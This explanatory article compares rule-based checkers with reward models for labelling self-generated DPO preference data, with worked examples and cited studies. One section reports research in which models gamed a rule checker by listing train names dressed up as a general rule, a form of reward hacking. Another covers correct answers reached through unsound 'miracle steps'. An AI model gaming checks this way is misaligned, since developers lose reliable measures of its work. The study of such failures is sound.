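# Filtering Self-Generated Preference Data: Rules Compared with Reward Models

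## What self-generated preference data is and what a filter decides

A preference dataset for a language model contains prompts, each with two answers and a label marking the better one. Training on it makes the model more likely to produce the better answers and less likely to produce the worse ones. This stage usually follows pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Human annotators can supply the labels, but this is expensive. Self-generated preference data avoids most of that expense. The model being trained, called the policy, writes both answers, and an automatic filter labels one "chosen" and the other "rejected".

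Developers still use the method in current models. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 100,000 preference pairs. For its writing tasks, the developers sampled answers from their own model, scored them with an in-house reward model, and paired them by score.

### From one prompt to a set of pairs

In a made-up example, the prompt is "A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 of the pencils. How many are left?" The correct result is 69. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Here the policy has produced eight answers.

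| Answer | Final result as written | Correct? | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 69 | yes | ordinary worked solutions |
| E | sixty-nine | yes | right working, result in words |
| F | 99 | no | long and confident; adds the 15 instead of subtracting it |
| G | 99 | no | short; makes the same mistake as F |
| H | 84 | no | stops after the multiplication |

The whole procedure runs as follows.

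1. Take a prompt.
2. Sample N answers to it from the policy (here N = 8).
3. Label the answers with a filter, either as good or bad or with a score.
4. Form pairs of one better and one worse answer. With perfect labels, the five correct and three wrong answers allow 15 different pairs.
5. Train the policy on the pairs from all prompts, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO).
6. If desired, start again with the newly trained policy as the writer.

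In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a rule to filter mostly self-generated preference data for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 for training. Their policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, wrote 30 solutions to each problem. A solution won if its final result matched the reference answer exactly and lost otherwise. They dropped problems that had no wrong solutions and paired winners with losers to make ten pairs for each remaining problem, or 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They also included a human-written solution among the winners in case the policy found no correct one, so a small part of the dataset was not self-generated.

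Other groups keep the loop but change how the answers are labelled. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) sampled four answers per prompt and had the policy itself rate each from 0 to 5, averaging three ratings to reduce noise. They used the highest-rated answer as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected, and made no pair if the ratings tied. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) sampled 64 answers and scored them with a separate reward model. They used the top answer as chosen and rejected the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average, rather than the lowest-scoring one.

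### What DPO does with a pair

The mathematics begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102.

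The older way to use such preferences has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting copy called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best policy π* for that penalised objective has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

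$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other, the two Z terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

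$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

The policy being trained is π_θ, where θ denotes its adjustable parameters. h(y) is the logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is positive if training has made answer y more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The chosen answer is y_w (for "winner"), the rejected one is y_l ("loser"), and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

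This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, the bracket is zero, and the loss is about 0.693. If training with β = 0.1 doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626. It falls to the same value if the chosen answer instead becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one.

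A correct label does not guarantee that training will make the policy more likely to write the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues saw the probability of their chosen solutions fall during plain DPO training. When they added a loss term that directly rewards probability on the chosen solution, test accuracy after one round was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% without it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists about a dozen papers that report the effect, under the name probability displacement.

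Plain DPO uses only the filter's ranking of the two answers, so reward model scores of 8.1 and 2.3 produce the same training example as scores of 8.1 and 8.0. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they used a reward model trained on English-only preference data to label answers in other languages. Its scores don't need to be comparable across languages as long as the ranking within each language is sound. The gap between the scores, called the margin, can matter only if someone uses it to decide which pairs go into the dataset.

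The order matters a good deal. Under the simplifying assumption that chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO would reach if training ran to its optimum:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where π_w and π_l are the frequencies of an answer among the chosen and among the rejected. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. An answer that turns up twice as often among the chosen as among the rejected would gain a factor of about a thousand over one that turns up equally often in both. Real training stops far short of that, but the formula shows how a modest, consistent lean in the filter can grow into a strong habit of the policy.

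Random labelling mistakes can get extra weight in training because the DPO update gives a pair more weight when the policy currently ranks the two answers against the label. If training on other pairs has already led the policy to favour A over F, a pair mislabelled with F as chosen gets more weight than a correctly labelled one.

### Prompt selection, labelling and pair selection

People use the word "filtering" for three different decisions, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

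Prompt selection means choosing which questions are worth sampling answers to. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places this step before any answers are generated, and warns that reusing every prompt from supervised fine-tuning can cause some overfitting. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested prompt selection in isolation, choosing prompts with a prediction that takes little compute. Accuracy rose on two of six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points, for the same number of generated tokens. Those experiments used online reinforcement learning, where the model learns from new answers as it generates them, so the figures do not carry over directly to a fixed set of DPO pairs.

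The labelling step determines which answer is better. For the pencil question, it has to group E with A to D and exclude F.

The last step, pair selection, decides which labelled pairs to train on. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, matches each of the two best-scoring attempts at a task with each of the two worst. Of these four pairs, it keeps only those in which the preferred attempt has a higher score. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trains on 10% of the pairs in existing preference datasets.

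The decisions can overlap in practice. If an answer check finds all eight answers correct, or all eight wrong, there is no pair to form, so labelling in effect removes the prompt.

### Rules, reward models and LLM judges

A rule is an explicit criterion, fixed in advance, for labeling an answer by its properties. "The last number in the answer equals 69" is a rule, and so is a program that runs code against tests.

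A reward model is trained on preference labels to give each answer a single numerical score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to collect pairs of chosen and rejected answers and then fit the scores to them with the Bradley–Terry formula above. The labels may come from people, answer checks or other language models, and the reward model learns their errors along with their correct judgments.

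An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare answers, with no trained score output. Yuan and colleagues used a prompt with five criteria worth one point each, from relevance to a perfect fit with the user's question. A judge differs from a rule, even when its criteria are written down, because a language model has to interpret them and its rating can change from one sample to the next.

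The policy can also supply labels without a judging prompt or a separate scorer. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) first train the policy on a small human-labelled set. For each new pair of answers, they then label as chosen the one whose probability that training raised more. Because these labels can be wrong, the method softens the ones on which the model is least confident.

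### False accepts and false rejects

A filter makes a false accept when it treats a bad answer as good, and a false reject when it treats a good answer as bad. A check for the digits "69" would falsely reject E. A scorer that favours length and a confident tone might falsely accept F.

Rejections like E's are common. *TinyV* (2025) documents rule-based checks that reject correct mathematical answers because of a space, as in "2 x" versus "2x", or a plus sign before an infinity symbol. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers that a Gemini model had judged correct. A rule-based checker agreed on 22.2% of them and a trained checking model on 78.7%, with the most misses on lists and free text. Some of Gemini's verdicts may be wrong, but its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

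Learned filters accept wrong answers and reject correct ones too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such error rates, cites a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and an LLM checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

A reward model only produces scores. Its errors affect training when a cut-off or a pairing step turns those scores into labels. The damage depends on the pair. Choosing A over E teaches the policy to write numbers in digits, which may do no harm, but choosing F over A teaches it to add where it should subtract.

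### Why the policy writes its own answers

DPO adjusts the probabilities of the answers in its dataset, which has little effect on the policy's ordinary behaviour if the policy would almost never write those answers. The policy's own samples show what it actually produces, including its mistakes. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that sampling from the policy during training helps most when good answers are improbable under the reference model. When they are already likely, simpler training on a fixed dataset can work as well.

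Zhang and colleagues compared training a 9-billion-parameter model on its own answers with training it on another model's. With its own answers, the model beat its starting point in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. With the other model's answers, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The other model had only 3 billion parameters, though, so weaker answers may explain part of the difference. *Index SLM Technical Report* compares two sources of refusals to use as the chosen answers to unsafe requests. Human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself had neither effect.

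Self-generated data has drawbacks. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) notes that two answers from one policy are often alike in style and content, which weakens the training signal. Pan and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that too much of the policy's own output can make training unstable. But their own experiments used at most a 20% share, and the GSM8K loop above improved with training data that came almost entirely from the policy.

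The more serious danger is that the policy's habitual errors recur in the data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 random samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made these consistent errors as often as smaller models did, or slightly more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are the same. For an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the chance was 0.51 with step-by-step reasoning on and 0.38 with it off. In the pencil example, it is one in three, because the wrong answers F, G and H form three pairs and only F and G match.

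When a model repeats a wrong answer, the filter's mistakes multiply, because a filter that accepts the answer 99 once is likely to accept it again. If all eight answers to a question are 99, a check against the correct answer rejects them all and the prompt drops out. A reward model still ranks the eight, and the pairing step can still make one of them the chosen answer. Scoring with a different model helps only if that model does not have a shared bias, a tendency to approve the errors the policy tends to make. There is some reason for hope, since Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one 14-billion-parameter model consistently got wrong.

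## Labelling pairs with rules

A program that compares an answer with a known solution isn't trained, so it can't share learned biases with the policy. It takes little compute to run, and a developer can read the code to find out why an answer failed. *Checking the Checkers* cites a review of reinforcement learning that argues automatic checks practically rule out cheating, because no model can trick a compiler or a proof checker. However, most rules used to label preference data are much less strict than a proof checker. They misjudge answers too, and their mistakes depend on exactly what they compare.

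### Matching a reference answer

The simplest rule, which Pang and colleagues used for GSM8K, is to check whether an answer matches the reference answer. Many checkers also standardize the notation before comparing. Answers that match go into a chosen pool and the others into a rejected pool, and each pair is made by drawing one answer from each pool.

Suppose the rule for the pencil question is "the last number written in digits equals 69". Answers A to D pass, and F, G and H fail. E is correct but also fails, because it gives its result as "sixty-nine" and its last digits come from its working, perhaps the 15 in "84 − 15". If the pairing step draws the rejected answer at random from the four that fail, it picks E one time in four, which trains the policy against a correct answer. The rule also excludes the three valid pairs in which E should be preferred to F, G or H.

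A false reject such as E would only be missing from the training set in supervised fine-tuning on accepted answers, but in preference data it adds a wrong label. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because answers like E still make up the same share of the sample.

The damage grows as the policy improves. Suppose the policy answers correctly with frequency p, and the rule falsely rejects a fraction r of the correct answers but accepts no wrong ones. The share of correct answers in the rejected pool is then

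$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}.$$

For the pencil question, p is 5/8 and r is 1/5, which gives the one in four above. If the policy is right 90% of the time and r stays at 1/5, the share rises to 64%. With that same policy, the share is still 31% when r is only 5%.

One remedy is to give the rule a third outcome, so that answers it cannot parse go into neither pool. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) did this for a model that looks at screenshots from before and after an action on a phone and judges whether the action worked and helped with the task. Each response ends in a yes or a no. GPT-5.2 drafted labels for the 880 steps in the training set, and the researchers corrected them by hand. For each step, they sampled five responses from the policy, discarded any that were cut short or malformed, and sorted the rest by whether the verdict matched the label. They then paired up to two rejected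 responses per step with a correct one each, which produced 559 pairs.

A response counted as wrong only if it contained a readable verdict opposite to the label. This requirement is easy to apply when there are only two possible verdicts. In free-form mathematics, a rule may extract the wrong number without flagging an error, for example by treating the 15 in E's working as the result.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

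Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often widely used mathematics checkers make this mistake. The method needs no human graders. It rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as putting a full stop after ½, and has the checker compare the two versions. Any rejection is then a false reject. Rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, reveal false accepts in the same way.

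Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The acceptance rates below cover only the notations that each checker is meant to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation; fractions versus decimals |
| Cascade comparing text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | no verdict at all, often on unreduced fractions |
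| Math-Verify library, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93% of failures) |
| Math-Verify library, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation (74% of failures) |

The last two rows come from the same library, but the two settings gave different results on 49.9% of the comparisons. Earlier documentation reported that one checker accepted about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the rejections to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. In this audit, Math-Verify's biggest problems were full stops and line breaks, which are easy to strip out.

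The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer when it returned a verdict. All its failures were crashes and parsing errors. Recording "no verdict" as "wrong" turns these failures into false rejects, but a developer who leaves the answers unlabelled loses only some data.

These rates are for artificial rewrites, and that fault would not affect a policy that never puts a full stop after its result. About 2,000 of the reference answers were also synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers swapped places. Implementations still differ by up to about 31 points, so the choice of checker matters a good deal.

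A rule can produce a preference pair only when some of the policy's answers to a prompt pass and others fail. Suppose the checker rejects any result that ends with a full stop. If the policy always adds one, no answer passes and the prompt drops out. If it adds one half the time, the rule produces pairs of correct answers that differ only in punctuation, and DPO trains the policy to omit the full stop.

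The audit also found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers when the correct number is large, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected them all. The average error rate of 16% doesn't show this pattern. The fault might never appear on a dataset of grade-school problems, but on counting problems with large answers it would affect nearly every near miss.

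### Tests and constraint checkers

Some tasks have many acceptable answers, so they can't be checked against a single reference. For code, the usual rule is to run each program against a set of tests and treat it as good if it passes them all. A constraint checker does something similar for instructions. If the prompt asks for exactly three sentences that avoid the word "very", a short program can count the sentences and search for the word. Answers that meet the constraints go into the chosen pool and the rest into the rejected pool.

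These rules tend to accept answers they should reject. The checker above accepts a three-sentence reply even if it ignores the user's question. If the only test for a sorting function uses the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes reward checks that run only tests visible to the model, or that take a program's printed output as proof that it works. It recommends testing the checker on deliberately bad answers before training begins. Xin cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which 28.5% of the tasks accepted incorrect repairs.

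Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the loophole is easy to see in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a general rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for each train. A model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a general rule. Some models disguised the list as a rule by referring to individual cars.

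The researchers detected this by renaming all the trains and cars, without changing colours or other properties, and checking the same answer again. Unlike a genuine rule, a list of the old names fails this second check. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the first check but failed the second, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort and more than 80 at its highest.

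Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, since models without that training never showed it. The observational evidence is mixed, because two of the three Olmo 3 models trained that way didn't show it either, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI's models were trained.

In a stronger, controlled experiment, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the simple check as the reward, the reward for passing it diverged from the reward under renaming around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

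That was online reinforcement learning, in which the policy can drift towards whatever passes the check. A fixed set of DPO pairs can contain only the shortcuts that the policy was already taking when the answers were sampled, though the simple check would still label those as good answers. The renaming test is also a rule, so a developer who notices a loophole can often close it without a learned scorer.

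Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that what developers can observe during RLVR training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Their correction relies on extra feedback from audits that check whether answers are really correct.

### Correct results from unsound reasoning

An answer check also accepts a solution that reaches the right result by bad reasoning. A ninth answer to the pencil question might add 7 and 12 to get 19, then add 50 for no reason and arrive at 69. The number-matching rule would put it in the chosen pool, and the pairing step might then set it against H, which multiplied correctly but stopped too early. DPO raises or lowers the probability of one whole answer relative to the other, so training on this pair would favour the invalid reasoning over H's correct multiplication.

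Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people examine correct results from a 4-billion-parameter model that had trained on an answer check. They sorted the flaws into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
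| Overgeneralisation | testing n = 1, 2, 3 and concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | jumping to the right result with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

An error that doesn't affect the result may be harmless in a chosen answer, but a miracle step teaches the policy to skip the derivation. Memorized answers may explain many of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the correct result was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that guessing or easy problems could also contribute.

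Unsound solutions are much more common on harder problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual inspection of a 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. About 8% of the solutions with correct final answers had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, and the share rose from below 5% at the easiest level to 30% at the hardest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, saw the same rise with difficulty in later open models when people checked the solutions step by step. They warn that filtering synthetic data by final answer lets these solutions into training.

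More capable models also sometimes reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which all of their small model's correct answers were unsoundly reasoned. GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of its 29 correct answers to these problems, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The selection was deliberately harsh and the models date from 2025, so these rates are not typical of current systems. An answer check probably lets in few bad solutions for easy arithmetic, but it may let in many for problems near the limit of what the policy can do.

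Checking the reasoning usually requires more than a pure rule. Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to score solutions against a list of requirements for each problem, and used it instead of the answer check in online reinforcement learning. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the lists and judged the results, but a comparison with human reviewers showed no sign that it favoured the new method.

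Yes-or-no questions are even easier to answer correctly by luck, since a guess will match the label about half the time. Guo and colleagues note that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. When a guess matches, the whole response is labelled as chosen, even if its explanation is wrong.

### Ordered criteria

When several qualities matter, a developer can rank them and prefer the answer that does better on the first quality where the two answers differ. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used such a rule for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each answer had to rely on ten passages supplied with the question. Half the time, the passage containing the answer was missing.

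If the passage was present, the rule ranked an attempted answer above a refusal. If both answers were attempts, it compared their faithfulness to the passages, then correctness, then completeness. If the passage was missing, the rule ranked a refusal above an attempt and compared nothing else. Ties produced no pair.

Four models answered 100 questions, each with six different sets of passages, which gave 2,400 answers. Comparing the four answers to the same question and passages two at a time gave 3,600 comparisons, and 1,220 of these became preference pairs.

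| Deciding criterion | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer behaviour, evidence present (attempt wins) | 610 | 50% |
| Answer behaviour, evidence missing (refusal wins) | 347 | 28% |
| Faithfulness | 169 | 14% |
| Correctness | 56 | 5% |
| Completeness | 38 | 3% |

One of the dataset's four criteria decided most of the pairs. Correctness decided only 56, because it was used only when two answers tied on behaviour and faithfulness. Training on these pairs to make a model more accurate in law would mainly teach it when to answer.

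The order of the criteria also reflects a value judgement. When the evidence is present, a wrong attempt ranks above a refusal because behaviour comes before correctness. Roughly a fifth of the attempts on these sets of passages fell short on at least one of the three later criteria. A lawyer might well prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, and putting correctness first would reverse some of the labels that favour wrong attempts.

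A rule orders the answers, but it relies on four attributes that a language model judge assigned after reading each answer. Four such judges agreed almost perfectly on behaviour, meaning whether an answer was an attempt or a refusal. On faithfulness they agreed 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' attributes, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and 1.2% reversed. This result depends heavily on behaviour, which decided most pairs and was the easiest attribute to judge. The researchers acknowledge that agreement among model judges cannot replace a check by lawyers.

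Chosen and rejected answers differed in length, even though no criterion mentioned it. When an attempt beat a refusal, the chosen answer averaged 94 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected one 11. When a refusal beat an attempt, the averages were 12 and 104. A model can therefore score well on many pairs by learning which length to favour.

The researchers used the pairs to train models to score legal answers. Training on the original pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When they rewrote refusals and other rejected answers to even out the lengths, accuracy reached 81.8%. The test pairs were rewritten in a similar way, so part of the gain may come from that match. Other models wrote all the answers in this dataset, but the length gap would probably appear with self-generated answers too, since refusals tend to be short whichever model writes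 them.

### Pairs and prompts that rules leave out

The eight answers to the pencil question form 28 pairs. A perfect answer check can label only 15 of them, because the other 13 contain either two correct answers or two wrong ones, and the check can't distinguish a clear explanation from a clumsy one.

Adding criteria reduces ties but does not eliminate them. The legal rule left about two thirds of its comparisons undecided. Franzone and colleagues also dropped conciseness from an earlier list of criteria, partly because it is often subjective in legal answers. Tone, helpfulness and style are also subjective, which makes them hard to put into a rule. For a prompt such as "write a letter of condolence", a program can check the length but little else that the reader cares about.

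Abstention also changes which prompts remain in the dataset, since those whose answers all pass or all fail drop out. If the policy is right with probability p on a prompt and writes N independent answers, a perfect check finds both correct and wrong ones with probability

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Success rate on the prompt | Chance of a pair, 5 samples | Chance of a pair, 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
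| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% or 10% | 41% | 96% |
| 99% or 1% | 5% | 26% |

With few samples, the prompts that remain are mostly those on which the policy is inconsistent. Losing the easy prompts may do little harm, since the policy has little left to learn from them, but without the hardest ones, its most stable errors never appear as rejected responses. Pang and colleagues avoided some of this loss by adding human-written solutions to their winning responses.

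The loss can be large. In the Q-Reflector data, with at most two pairs per step, at least 321 of the 880 steps contributed no pairs. Some dropped out because disagreements about the label were not resolved, and others because the five responses did not include both a usable right response and a usable wrong one.

False rejects keep prompts in the dataset that should have dropped out. Suppose the policy always answers a certain kind of question correctly, and the checker falsely rejects 5% of its answers at random. With 30 samples per prompt, 79% of these prompts would still yield pairs, and every pair would be mislabelled, with a correct answer in the rejected slot.

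### Labelling answers by their source

A provenance rule labels an answer by its source, regardless of its content. A common version labels a stronger or larger model's answer as chosen and the policy's own answer as rejected. This rule needs no reference answer and can label a pair for every prompt, including open-ended ones. However, only one answer in each pair is self-generated, and the label is wrong whenever the policy wrote the better answer.

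In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on safety training. They used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on several datasets built from the same 10,000 prompts. One dataset used GPT-4o's answers as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. Another used only the policy's answers, with a reward model picking the best and the worst. They then sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and counted the responses to which GPT-4o gave the worst possible harm rating.

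After training on the provenance pairs, the six models gave such responses to between 30% and 66% of the requests. After training on self-generated pairs labelled by a reward model, the range was 1% to 29%. When the training prompts came from a general dataset, the methods differed by only a point or two on average on general knowledge and reasoning tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the problem.

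The two datasets differ in both the source of the answers and how they were labelled. A further comparison partly separates these factors. When a reward model chose the best and worst answers from a pool written by 11 models, harmful response rates fell to between 4% and 39%, far lower than with the provenance rule, even though many of the answers still came from other models. Self-generated pairs gave even lower rates on all six models, but with 100 requests per model, several of those differences are too small to be conclusive. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from always choosing answers from one source and rejecting those from the other.

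Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how easily a model can tell the two sources apart. A simple linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the policy's almost perfectly. During DPO on these pairs, the training loss fell close to zero within the first few steps, whereas it declined slowly on the self-generated pairs. The policy could fit the labels by learning superficial features of GPT-4o's writing, without learning which answers were safe. This fits the earlier formula for DPO's optimum, which amplifies any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, even one unrelated to quality.

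Across the datasets, the safest models came from pairs whose chosen and rejected answers the classifier could separate moderately well, so more overlap between the two is not always better. When the answers were almost indistinguishable, the labels may have carried too little information about safety.

The researchers could not identify the superficial cue. They ran three controls on a similar dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with the policy's own and gave a harmful response rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores.

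## Labelling pairs with a reward model

A reward model scores any text it receives, so it can usually produce a pair for a prompt where a rule would produce none. For the same reason, it also ranks answers that it has no good basis for ranking.

### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually start from an existing language model. They replace its last layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, with a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. Then they train the model on preference pairs. For a single pair, the loss that Malik and colleagues use is

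$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula turned into a penalty. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the direction of the label, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

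The reward model learns any property that tends to separate chosen from rejected answers in its training pairs. That property may be correctness, but it may also be length, politeness or neat formatting, because the formula has no term for correctness.

How well a reward model judges responses depends on both the model it is built from and the preference pairs it is trained on. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models under controlled conditions, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. One public collection of preference pairs helped more with safety, and another helped more with factual accuracy. For every starting model, training on both collections gave better average results than training on either alone.

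A reward model can also learn from ratings. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes one trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples to predict five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The overall score is a weighted sum of the five predictions. NVIDIA found that models trained this way were better at separating real helpfulness from length than models trained on pairwise comparisons.

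### From scores to chosen and rejected answers

Suppose a reward model with a weakness for long, confident answers scores the eight answers to the pencil question as follows.

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| F (long and confident, result 99) | 4.1 | no |
| A | 3.6 | yes |
| B | 3.3 | yes |
| C | 3.1 | yes |
| D | 2.8 | yes |
| E (result in words) | 2.2 | yes |
| G (short, result 99) | 0.7 | no |
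| H (result 84) | −0.4 | no |

The reward model's scores are mostly right. All five correct answers score above G and H, and E's unusual notation does not lower its score much. But the training data also depend on how the developer turns the scores into pairs.

| Pairing method | Pairs from this prompt | Effect of F's high score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | F over H | The only pair contains two wrong answers and favours adding the 15 |
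| Highest against a random other answer | F over one of the other seven | The rejected answer is correct five times in seven |
| All ordered pairs | 28 pairs | Five pairs favour F over a correct answer, and ten favour a correct answer over G or H |

An answer check would never produce the pair F over H, because both answers fail it. When training uses all ordered pairs, the ten good labels partly offset the five bad ones. Some of the other 13 pairs teach only the reward model's stylistic preferences.

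Developers often pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. *BEACON* (2025) does this with 16 answers scored by a reward model, and drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method with four answers scored by an LLM judge. Because judges often give equal ratings, the developers picked one of the tied top answers at random and up to two of the tied bottom ones. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that developers who pay human annotators also choose between labelling one pair per prompt and labelling all of them. With a reward model, extra pairs need no extra scoring, so the choice depends on what the policy learns from them.

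Pairs can also include answers that score between the highest and the lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) takes seven points from each prompt's scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. These give 21 combinations of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, and the researchers trained a separate policy with DPO on each.

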